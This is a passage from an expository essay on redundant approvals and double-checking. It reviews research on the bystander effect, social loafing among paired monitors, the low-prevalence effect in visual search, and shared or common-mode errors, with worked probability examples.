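Barleben and O’Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, trace the study of diffusion of responsibility to the murder of Catherine Genovese in the 1960s. People thought her neighbours had heard her cries for help, and wanted to know why nobody had come. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether the number of witnesses could be the reason. Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having an epileptic seizure. Some believed nobody else could hear it, while others believed one or four more people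 were listening. There were no other listeners, and the seizure was a recording.

Of the students who thought they were the only witness, 85% reported the emergency before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% for those who thought there was one other witness and 31% for those who thought there were four. Students who thought there were other witnesses were also slower to report it. They knew that somebody else could act but could neither see nor hear how anyone else was reacting, so they were not copying other people's calm.

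The victim needs at least one person to help. Darley and Latané could not directly observe how often that would happen, because the other witnesses did not exist, but it can be calculated by assuming that each witness would have behaved like the real participants, independently of the others.

| Witnesses | Chance that each one reports | Chance that at least one reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
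| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The individual rate of helping falls by almost two-thirds, while the victim's chance of getting help hardly changes. This resembles the constant-cost case of the incentive models, where several approvers together make only as much effort as one. The largest and smallest groups were each tested with only 13 students, so the near-perfect match in the victim's chances is partly luck. Still, each person can do much less without the group doing worse.

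Researchers have since studied real emergencies on surveillance footage. Liebst and colleagues (2019) observed 764 bystanders to 81 violent incidents in Copenhagen and found that each bystander was less likely to intervene when more people were present. Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined whether anyone intervened in 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander did something to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present. Together, the studies suggest that extra people can improve the group's response even though each person is less likely to act. However, the studies cover different incidents, and a busy street may differ from a quiet one in other ways.

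An organisation needs to measure both how carefully each approver works and how many errors the approvers stop together, and to compare both with what one person achieves alone. If it measures only how carefully each approver works, it could abolish a second approval that was stopping some errors. It might also keep a second approval without noticing how little each person was contributing, if it counts only the errors stopped.

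The students knew that something was wrong and only had to decide whether to act. An approver must first look for a problem and then decide whether to raise it. Loafing mostly affects the search, while diffusion of responsibility can also affect the decision, as when an approver notices an odd figure and assumes that a colleague will query it. But approvers, unlike bystanders, can't leave a problem to others by doing nothing, because they have to put their names to an action before it can go ahead. This may make them less willing to stay silent about a problem they have seen.

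### Two people monitoring one automated system

The experiments closest to parallel checking come from psychologists in Berlin, who simulated a chemical plant's control room on a computer. In the version Cymek and colleagues used in 2016, each participant did three jobs at once: working out orders for chemicals by mental arithmetic, opening and closing valves to replace coolant, and monitoring an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber in turn and proposed what to do.

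To verify a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two readings and compare them with what the system reported. Each diagnosis vanished after five seconds unless the participant started checking it, and opening a reading added three seconds. Checking took time away from the other two jobs. The session lasted about 48 minutes and included 144 diagnoses. All were correct, because the experimenters wanted participants to learn to trust the system, as people do with most real automation.

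Some of the 36 participants worked alone. The experimenters told the others that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the pair's joint performance would count. The partners sat behind dividers and were not allowed to talk. Neither received an alert if the other found a failure.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
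| Each member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| At least one member of a pair | 125 | 87% |

Each member of a pair checked about a quarter fewer diagnoses than a person working alone. If both had checked independently at the solo rate, they would together have covered about 137 diagnoses, or 95%. They covered 125, which was not statistically significantly different from the 112 covered by one person. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second monitor.

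The conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. Pairs left an average of 19 diagnoses unchecked, about two-fifths fewer than the 32 left by lone participants. With so few pairs, this difference could be chance, but a real benefit of that size could also go undetected. The data do show that pairs did much worse than the product rule would predict from the solo rate.

Poor coordination was part of the problem. Two people made about 169 checks between them, or about 85 each, which was more than enough to cover all 144 diagnoses. But they checked about 44 diagnoses twice and left 19 unchecked. If they had been able to talk, they could have taken alternate diagnoses and covered them all, with each doing far less work than a lone participant. That would have worked here because a full check was almost certain to reveal a failure. It would work poorly for approvers who can read a document carefully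 and still miss the error.

Having a partner made less difference at first to how much each person checked, and pairs clearly outperformed lone participants in the first two of 12 four-minute blocks. After that, lone participants checked slightly more as they got used to the task, and members of pairs checked slightly less, so most of the pairs' advantage disappeared. A brief trial could therefore make a second approval look more effective than it would be later.

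The paired participants knew that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring. Yet when Cymek and colleagues asked how motivated and liable they had felt, their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had worked alone. Managers may therefore learn little from asking approvers how diligent they are.

Two earlier experiments by members of the same research group also found that people checked less when paired. In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues compared people who believed they were working alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automation. The second group verified the automation less often and had a higher risk of missing failures. According to Cymek and colleagues, however, the lone participants checked nearly everything, which left pairs little room to do better, and the experimenters did not compare a pair's combined work with one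 person's.

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, added a third group to the design. Their 46 participants worked alone, in pairs, or in pairs whose members expected the experimenters to track their individual monitoring and report it to them. Participants in ordinary pairs checked less than the other two groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

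Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) combined both designs in two experiments that compared the same three groups and also measured how well each pair did as a team. When members of pairs did not expect individual feedback, they checked significantly less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair as a team did no better than one person. When they expected individual feedback after the experiment, they checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and the pairs outperformed individuals.

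A drop of 25% would ordinarily mean that each person found three-quarters as many failures as someone working alone, not that the detection rate fell by 25 percentage points. If two people's misses are independent, such a drop wipes out the benefit of adding the second person once one person alone would find about 89% of failures. If one person alone finds 60%, each of two would find 45%, and together they would find 70%. If one alone finds 95%, each of two would find 71%, and together they would find only 92%. So the same amount of loafing does the most harm where individual checkers are already very good, as Sagan's and Bunn's curves for guards also implied.

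If the figure did mean 25 percentage points, adding a second person would never improve detection under the same assumption. Two people whose detection rates each drop by 25 points match one person working alone only when the lone person finds 75% and each of the pair finds 50%. Otherwise, the pair finds less.

The feedback result is the most useful one for designing approvals. People working in pairs still knew that a colleague was duplicating their work, yet they stopped loafing when they expected to learn their own results. Redundancy by itself therefore did not make them careless. Under the incentive models, free-riding should disappear if each approver is held accountable for errors they missed but a colleague caught. Here, expecting feedback was enough, as the Collective Effort Model would predict.

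Feedback on what each person missed is easier to give in a laboratory. Cymek knew which failures the automation had produced and which ones each participant had found. An organisation usually doesn't know which errors its approvers have missed, unless it plants some or one approver catches what another has passed. It could record how long each person keeps a document open, but people can look without paying attention. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had students inspect circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. Both groups uncovered nearly the whole of each board. Yet of five defects that the robot missed, the students working after it found 3.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. If an employer rewards approvers for scrolling to the last page, they may scroll without reading carefully.

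Earlier studies of air crews raised the same doubts. Skitka and colleagues (2000) and Mosier and colleagues (2001) compared how two-person crews and individuals used automated flight systems. They counted errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation has not flagged it, and errors of commission, in which people follow the automation when it is wrong. Crews made about as many of both as individuals did. Skitka's crews were students, but Mosier's were professional pilots, so inexperience cannot explain the lack of benefit from a second person. Neither team measured how much each person monitored, so the crews may have loafed, or both members may have trusted the same faulty instrument.

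### From the laboratory to real approvals

Nearly all the direct evidence on monitoring effort comes from people with no professional stake in the outcome. In the 2016 experiment, 35 of the 36 participants were students, and participants received 15 euros or course credit however well they monitored. The plant was imaginary, so overheating would have harmed nobody. A bank official or weapons technician who lets an error through may lose a career, and under the Collective Effort Model, people work harder when they care more about the outcome.

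However, high stakes do not remove the temptation to rely on a colleague. In the constant-cost case of the incentive models, if the expected loss rises from 100 to 10,000 times the cost of a unit of effort, a lone approver's miss probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. When there are two approvers, each one's miss probability falls from 10% to 1%. Each is still 100 times more likely to miss an error than a lone approver, and the pair together does no better than a lone approver. Professional approvers may therefore be far more careful than the students and still lose the benefit of the second check.

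Laboratory experiments may understate the problem. Cymek suggests that people at work might feel less observed than participants in an experiment, and might loaf more. Sessions of less than an hour are also weak evidence of how someone behaves after approving hundreds of sound payments with the same trusted colleague. Given the slow decline among paired monitors, the gap might keep growing over months, but an organisation might also catch and correct the worst neglect in that time.

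The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. If the 36 participants in the 2016 experiment were split evenly, the difference between the groups had to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. An experiment that small would usually miss an effect of 0.44, the average in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis, and would overestimate it whenever the result was significant. The observed difference was about 0.74, so the true one may well be smaller. If individual effort drops only modestly, a second approver would provide more of the expected benefit than the Berlin results suggest.

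The monitoring experiments agree with one another, but they come from one research group and use similar simulations, so replications from other laboratories would be useful. When Ingham and colleagues repeated Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiment in 1974, they found a smaller loss than he had, with groups of six still pulling at 78% of their combined solo strength. In 2024, Cymek still described experimental research on redundant human checking as very scarce. Her later experiments, in which one person checked after another, gave more favourable results for pairs.

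## What happens when one person checks after another

In many approvals, one person signs an item and passes it to a second. Either may be tempted to check less carefully, the first because a colleague will look later and the second because a colleague has already looked. But the first checker's misses are more likely to be caught. If the second checker can see what the first one passed, every fault the second finds counts against the first. Nobody checks after the second, so that person's misses may come to light only if they cause damage.

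The second checker also has less to find. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the difference. Suppose that 2% of items are faulty, and that the first checker misses 20% of the faults and never stops a sound item. Of 10,000 items, 200 are faulty. The first checker stops 160 of these and passes the other 40, along with all 9,800 sound items. The second checker therefore receives 9,840 items, of which 40, or about 0.4%, are faulty. In general, if a share p of items is faulty, and the first checker misses a fault with probability m and wrongly stops a sound item with probability f, the faulty share of the items passed on is

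p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)).

Wrongly stopped items make little difference. With f at 5%, the result rises only from 0.41% to 0.43%.

The first checker encounters one fault in every 50 items, and the second encounters one in every 246. If a careful reading takes five minutes, the second checker reads for more than 20 hours per fault in the pile, compared with about four hours for the first. Easing off for this reason is not unreasonable. Cheng's model contains the same discount for both checkers. The first has to work it out, but the second can learn it from finding nothing in item after item.

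This reasoning can go badly wrong if the second checker misjudges the first. A second checker who believes the first misses 5% of faults will expect about one fault in 980 passed items. If the first has relaxed and misses 40%, the actual rate is about one in 120, eight times as high.

### Why people miss rare errors

A second checker who tries to be as careful as the first may still miss more, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 using images somewhat like airport baggage scans. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that Wolfe's participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did.

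Fleck and Mitroff got much the same result. They asked people to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and to treat the task like airport security. Ten of the participants could answer only once per picture. They missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when one in 10 did and 31% when one in 50 did.

These rates roughly match what two checkers in a row would face. If a tenth of items are faulty and the first checker misses 19% of the faults, about 2% of the items passed on are faulty. At that prevalence, Fleck and Mitroff's searchers missed 31%. Together, the two checkers would miss 0.19 × 0.31, or 5.9% of all faults, even if their misses were otherwise independent. The product rule predicts 3.6% if both are assumed to miss 19%. The second checker would miss the same share of faults working alone on a pile with so few, so the difference is not due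 to loafing.

Cox (2026) writes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that low prevalence typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms. This suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target and stop searching sooner when they don't see one.

Some misses come from answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff gave ten other participants a key that reversed their previous answer. After corrections, these participants missed 4%, 10% and 10% of tools at the three levels of prevalence, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. They had noticed many of the rare tools, but too late to stop themselves from answering that there was none. An organisation could give approvers a similar chance to correct themselves by letting them withdraw a signature for a short time before it takes effect.

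That remedy suits quick decisions best. The participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff also cited a 2003 study in which the prevalence of disease had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected it, and they doubted that rarity explained many missed tumours.

Later evidence from a working clinic suggests otherwise. Over nine months, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed almost as rare as usual. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the mammographers missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. They found most of the cancers in the test, so the images cannot simply have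 been too hard to read. The effect seems to persist even among experts working at a slower pace.

An approver's chance of catching an error may depend on how common that kind of error is, as well as on how common errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver who regularly sends back forms with a missing date may therefore still overlook a kind of error that turns up once in 1,000 forms, and a good first checker makes every kind of error rarer for the next one.

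Adding a second searcher has had mixed results when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was mixing in bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, and it also raised false alarms. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that in a laboratory mammogram task by Kunar and colleagues, pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers.

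Airports use software that inserts fake threats into X-ray images of bags, so that screeners find something more often. An organisation could plant errors among the items it sends to a second approver for the same reason. Planted errors may be no better than a second person, though. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they did not improve detection over double screening.

A less laborious way to keep up the prevalence of faulty items that the second checker sees is to pass on the items the first checker rejected, without saying which they are. In the example with 10,000 items, a first checker who wrongly stops 5% of sound items rejects 650 items, 160 of them faulty. Passing these on adds about 7% to the second checker's work and raises the prevalence from 0.4% back to 2%. It is also necessary for blinding, because a second checker who receives only approved items can tell what the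 first verdict was. This applies even under a unanimity rule, where rechecking rejected items may seem wasteful because one objection has already blocked the action.

### When the second checker can see the first verdict

The prevalence effect and social loafing can both make a second checker miss more errors, and early experiments on sequential checking did not always separate the two effects. In a 1997 laboratory study by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek summarises, people looked for errors in a document. Those who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable checker did not.

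Bertović (2016) had people search ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks, pores and other flaws. Those who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people working alone, so she saw no sign that first checkers relax. She then told some second checkers that their colleague was highly experienced, and told others only that they had a colleague. This made no difference to how many flaws they found. The colleague had caught only 66% of the flaws, and seeing that work evidently influenced people more than hearing about the colleague's experience. But everyone in this comparison was a second checker, so both groups may have eased off equally.

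Learning from experience may also matter for the prevalence effect. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations of how common a target is affect people's search differently when they come from experience than when they come from instructions. Telling second approvers that errors still get through may therefore do less to keep them diligent than letting them find some errors themselves.

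Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested both positions in two experiments published in 2022. The experiments again used a simulated chemical plant, where participants had to do three tasks at once. One was quality control, which they did alone, as the first checker of a pair, or as the second. When the second checker could see the first's verdicts, they showed only that a product was deficient, not which measurement was wrong, so the second checker had to go through all the measurements to verify a verdict.

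In the blinded experiment, neither first nor second checkers loafed, although Cymek and Manzey had expected both to. In the nonblinded experiment, second checkers saw verdicts from a colleague who was nearly always right. They checked substantially less than people working alone, and their effort fell during the session. They also missed more of the defects that the first checker had let through. The first checkers, whose work was now open to inspection, did not reduce their effort.

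In both experiments, pairs together checked more products and found more defects than one person did. Loafing by the second checker reduced the benefit of the second check but did not eliminate it. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, by contrast, pairs monitored in parallel, and those who expected no individual feedback did no better than one person.

The second checkers who loafed did less work overall. They did not work harder on the parallel task for which they alone were responsible, so they were not shifting their attention to work where it would matter more, as a busy approver might claim to do.

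### The 2024 experiments

Approvers often have nothing else to do while they check, and most of what they check is sound. Cymek's 2024 experiments came closer to these conditions. Participants looked for the letter E, ignoring the letter F, in 320 images that imitated mammograms. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of the image they uncovered and for how long. The frame around the images changed colour if people took more than nine seconds per image on average, but they could keep searching as long as they liked.

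Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a cable or network linked them to a partner who inspected the same images before or after them. Their computers were not actually connected, and Cymek paired the results of first and second checkers afterwards. The analysis covered 60 people in the blinded experiment and 57 in the nonblinded one.

In the nonblinded experiment, second checkers saw marks on the images that they believed were their partner's, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks correctly identified all 27 targets in the first three quarters of the images. The last quarter contained nine more targets but had no marks. Cymek wanted to imitate a reliable colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

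| | Alone | First checker | Second checker | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: share of image uncovered | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Blinded: targets found, out of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Nonblinded: share of image uncovered | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Nonblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Nonblinded: targets found, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Nonblinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

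The blinded figures for targets are averages over the four quarters of the session. The nonblinded figures come from the last quarter, the only quarter in which second checkers had anything new to find.

Blinded checkers showed no sign of loafing in either position. Pairs found 71% of targets, compared with 40% for one person. The product rule predicts about 64% from the lone participants' rate. Pairs exceeded this because their members individually scored somewhat higher than the lone participants, though that difference could be chance. The rule predicts about 73% from the members' own scores, so their misses were close to independent.

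*Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, in which case a second look will often find what the first one missed. It also found that people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly, so a second look would help less with those.

In the nonblinded condition, second checkers spent about a fifth less time on each image than first checkers, a statistically significant difference. But they were only 8% faster than lone participants, which could easily be chance, so they may not have loafed at all. Much of the gap came from the first checkers, who took 17% longer than lone participants, a difference that fell just short of significance. They may have tried harder because a partner would see their marks.

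The 2024 study therefore confirms only part of the 2022 findings. As in 2022, blinded checkers kept up their effort, first checkers did not relax, and pairs outperformed individuals. But the large drop in effort among second checkers who could see the earlier verdicts did not recur. Cymek suspects that the competing tasks in 2022 had made people more willing to leave work to a partner. However, the 2024 experiments had only about 20 people in each group, so they could reliably detect only large differences and may have missed moderate loafing.

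The timing also differed. In 2022, second checkers eased off as they came to trust their colleague, but in 2024 they kept a fairly steady pace throughout, while lone participants and first checkers started slowly and sped up. Cymek mentions a "quick-check mentality" as one possible reason: people may treat a second inspection as a different and lighter job from the start. When she asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, second checkers averaged 5.2 out of 7 and first checkers 6.1, a difference just short of significance. At least some second checkers may have known they were doing less. An organisation could partly address this by telling second approvers exactly what it expects them to read.

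Second checkers who saw the first checker's marks also raised very few false alarms. In the last quarter, they helped raise the number of targets found from the first checker's four to six for the pair, while over the whole session they added only about 0.4 false alarms to the first checker's 3.8. Under a unanimity rule, where each additional approver normally adds false blocks, this would be an advantage of letting the second approver see the first verdict. The low number of false alarms also resembles the prevalence effect, in which people who rarely find anything become slower to call something a target.

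The prevalence effect may explain much of what second checkers did in the nonblinded experiments. For three quarters of the 2024 session, every target was already marked, so second checkers had nothing left to find, while participants working alone had 27 unmarked targets in the same images. A lone searcher with equally few targets might have searched just as quickly. Isolating loafing would require comparing second checkers with people working alone on images where finds are equally rare, but neither the 2022 nor the 2024 study included such a group. The remedy depends on the cause. Holding second approvers accountable should reduce loafing, but someone who is bored because there are no errors to find may need planted ones. The two causes are not completely separate, however, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation also helps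 people find rare targets.

Cymek's scripted partner probably made second checkers less careful than a real one would have. The real first checkers found fewer than half of the targets, so anyone who saw their marks would soon have learned how much was left to find. She suggests training new screeners by having them recheck the work of someone who is fairly good but not perfect, so they see that a second inspection finds things the first one missed.

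On the evidence so far, a relaxed first checker looks like the smaller danger. Bertović and all four experiments from 2022 and 2024 found no loafing by first checkers, although in interviews hospital staff have linked double-checking to a weaker sense of responsibility. First checkers in the nonblinded experiments may have stayed careful because they expected a partner to see their work. That cannot explain the result in the blinded experiments, where neither checker saw the other's verdicts and both had the same opportunity to free-ride as people who monitor in parallel.

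It is unclear why people loafed when they monitored a system side by side but not when they checked one after another without seeing each other's verdicts. Competing tasks cannot fully explain the difference, because the 2022 participants also had them. Perhaps people feel responsible for a batch of items they must finish and hand on, whereas two people watching the same screen do not know which of them should catch the next failure. These experiments did not compare the two arrangements directly.

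Cymek also did not find that blinded pairs did clearly better than nonblinded ones. In the last quarter of the session, blinded pairs found 70% of the targets and nonblinded pairs found 67%. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) did find a benefit from keeping checkers apart in a larger experiment, *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. However, partners who check together can talk each other into or out of an answer as well as see each other's verdicts, so the result is little evidence of how a signature on its own affects the next approver.

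### Looking without seeing

A second checker may carry out every step of a careful inspection and still pay less attention. That seems to have happened in the 2023 circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, which compared students working alone with students who checked boards after a robot. The analysis covered 42 students, who each searched 320 boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The robot only simulated an inspection, and the experimenters supplied its marks. The marks were correct for all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session and for 19 of the 24 in the last quarter.

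Both groups sped up from about 19 seconds per board to about 11, and they did not differ significantly in the time they took or the area they uncovered. Yet students who checked boards after the robot missed 34% of the five defects it had left unmarked, compared with 15% for students working alone. Both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

Cymek and colleagues think the students kept moving the mouse as routine but attended less to what it uncovered. They point to similar lapses in earlier research. People working with an automated assistant had opened the information that would have revealed an error, but afterwards had no idea what it was. In another study, most pilots looked at the display of their autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

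The evidence for this lapse is not especially strong. The statistical tests of area searched and search time covered only the first three quarters of the session, but the unmarked defects appeared in the last quarter. Average search times did look alike throughout. The difference in detection was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On a two-sided test, a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time if the robot had no effect. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but the result needs repeating with more people.

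It is also uncertain how much the robot itself contributed to the inattention. As in the nonblinded experiment of 2024, the second checkers had gone through three quarters of the session without finding anything new. They might have become just as inattentive checking after a human colleague with the same record, or working alone on boards without defects.

Even inattentive second checkers helped. The robot alone missed five of the 96 defects. After the students checked its work, an average of 1.7 remained, or about 2% of the total, assuming they left the robot's correct marks in place. Students working alone missed about 20% of all defects. An employer who saw only that the second checkers missed a third of the defects left by the robot might conclude that they were useless, because that figure leaves out the 91 defects the robot had already caught.

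### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. According to Snook's *Friendly Fire*, investigators found no culprit in almost two years of investigation.

In one common account of the case, each of the two fighter pilots relied on the other to identify the helicopters. If so, the pilot who looked first could have treated his identification as provisional because his colleague was going to confirm it, while the pilot who looked second could have treated it as settled. Each could have believed he was being careful but overestimated how sure the other was, like the second checker who thinks that the first misses 5% of faults when the true figure is 40%.

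Poor communication would make such a misunderstanding more likely. lemonodor's *Dysfunction* (2003), a blog post on a later analysis of the accident, lists the pilots' radio communications among the important factors and describes them as possibly the poorest ever given during a combat intercept. If a pilot reports only that he can see two helicopters, a colleague waiting for confirmation may take that as agreement about whose they are. An approval form with a single box to tick has the same weakness, since a tick can mean "I checked this" or "I have no reason to doubt the person who did".

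But the pilots' reliance on each other can have been only part of the cause. An official familiar with the investigations said that they had identified more than 130 mistakes, and the blog post also mentions rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over safety at every level of an organisation, from the people at the controls upwards. The two pilots may also have looked carefully and independently made the same mistake. If each had named the type of aircraft before hearing the other's answer, investigators would have been better able to tell these explanations apart, and any disagreement might have emerged before either pilot fired.

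## Mistakes that approvers share

Two approvers can work diligently and independently and still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy and an approver misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and an approver misses 65%. One approver misses 35% of errors overall, so the product rule predicts that two will both miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%.

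Both approvers miss the same easy error 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and the same hard one 42.25% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), so together they miss 21.25% of errors, the average of the two. Multiplying the approvers' miss rates gives the right result for each kind of error but not for the mixture. Of the errors the first approver misses, 93% are hard, so the second approver misses 61% of that group instead of the usual 35%.

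Let m be the chance that an approver misses a particular error, which now varies from one error to the next. For two equally able approvers,

chance that both miss = (average m)² + variance of m.

The variance measures how widely m spreads around its average. Here it is 0.09, which added to 0.1225 gives 0.2125. A variance is never negative, so uneven difficulty can only make the product rule too optimistic about two similar approvers. Eckhardt and Lee derived this result in 1985 for computer programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The gap widens as approvers are added:

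| Approvers | All miss, by the product rule | All miss, with uneven difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe an experiment with a similar pattern. Experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects in a first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. The totals were 60% after two inspections and 75% after three, compared with the 70% and 83% predicted by the product rule. After the sixth inspection, they found essentially nothing new. Declining effort could also explain the shortfall, but the inspectors knew it was an experiment and took it as a challenge.

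### Where shared mistakes come from

Checkers tend to miss the same errors however hard they try. One source of this dependence is that some errors are harder to spot than others. Another is shared training. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar training, status and responsibilities. Downer describes the same problem among engineers, whose separate teams tend to arrive at similar designs if they come from similar professional cultures and receive the problem in similar terms. Two approvers who learned the same wrong rule will both apply it, and applying it carefully won't reveal that it is wrong.

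Approvers may also rely on the same misleading information. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a taxpayer who hands an accounting firm a wrong but believable record of expenses. The firm cannot catch the error, however good its accountants are. But if the taxpayer also prepares a separate return, comparing the two returns should expose arithmetic errors, since the taxpayer and the firm are unlikely to make the same ones. Two approvers can therefore be independent for one kind of error and completely dependent for another.

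A checker who is told what to expect can repeat a colleague's mistake instead of catching it. At an assembly plant that Swain and Guttmann observed, an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a part should be fastened, then watch the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead, he asked the assembler for the figure. The assembler told him and tightened the part while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. If the assembler had remembered the wrong figure, the inspector would have approved it. The check would have caught an estimated 90% of errors if done properly, but Swain and Guttmann counted what the inspector did as no check at all. Nurses who tell a colleague what a double-check should find create the same risk.

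Deference to rank can make a check fail even after somebody has noticed the problem. At Tenerife in 1977, a senior KLM captain began his take-off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain answered firmly that it was, and nobody in the cockpit pressed the point. The collision killed 583 people. Pairing approvers of different rank may reduce the mistakes they share because of similar experience, but it gives the junior approver a reason to doubt a correct objection. An organisation can reduce this risk by having the junior approver record a verdict first.

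### One fault behind every check

Scott Sagan's third objection to adding guards at nuclear sites, after shirking and overcompensation, was common-mode error. The website Farnam Street quotes his definition of it as "a fault that causes all the components to fail". He warned that adding components could create such a fault. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* gives two of his examples: an extra aircraft engine may explode and bring down the plane, and an extra guard may be an infiltrator.

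In Downer's illustration, each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and any single working engine can keep it flying. These figures give a 2.8% chance of disaster with two engines and 3.9% with four. The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power, but they double the number that can explode.

A unanimity rule gives approvals some protection against this danger, because a corrupt or confused extra approver cannot push an action through alone. Approvers more often face a fault that was there before they looked. Downer reports a comparable case in which multiple engines failed in flight on a Lockheed L-1011. The same people had serviced all three engines and left the sealing rings off the oil lines of each.

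When the same fault misleads every approver, adding approvers cannot lower the share of missed errors below a certain level. Suppose that each approver misses 10% of errors, and that a tenth of those misses come from one faulty document that misleads everybody. At least 1% of errors will then get through. Two approvers together miss 1.8%, three miss 1.1% and five miss 1.0%, while the product rule predicts 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%.

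Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, replied that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis*, the journal that had published Sagan's, overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He divided related failures into cascading (or induced) failures, where one component's failure causes another's, and common-external-cause failures, where something outside the components makes them all fail. *Redundancy Killers* adds that both types make failures statistically dependent, unlike failures that coincide by chance.

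The two types of mistake need different remedies. If the first approver misreads a contract and the second relies on the first's summary, the mistake cascades, and withholding the summary would prevent this. If the contract contains a misleading clause, both approvers may misread it separately, and hiding the first approver's verdict from the second would not help.

Yellman's reply is persuasive about dependence alone. Two people cannot both miss an error more often than one of them does, so shared mistakes can make a second approver useless but not harmful. A second approver does harm only if something else gets worse, such as people's effort. Swain and Guttmann thought this would rarely, if ever, happen in nuclear plants. If a checker misses 10% of errors, the plant is worse off only when the worker makes more than ten times as many errors as they would without a checker. If the checker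 misses half, the worker has to make more than twice as many.

Overcompensation can also do harm, especially when the protection is weaker than people believe. Before 1982, the aviation industry considered the failure of all four engines on a Boeing 747 so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. That year, as Downer recounts, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash cloud.

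### Putting numbers on dependence

Swain and Guttmann wanted to estimate joint failures when no data on them existed. Their handbook divides dependence into five levels, with a formula for each. The formulas give the chance that the second person misses an error that the first has already missed, where N is the second person's chance of missing an error when working independently. In the last two columns, N is 0.1 and the first person also misses 10% of errors.

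| Dependence | Second person's miss probability after a first miss | With N = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

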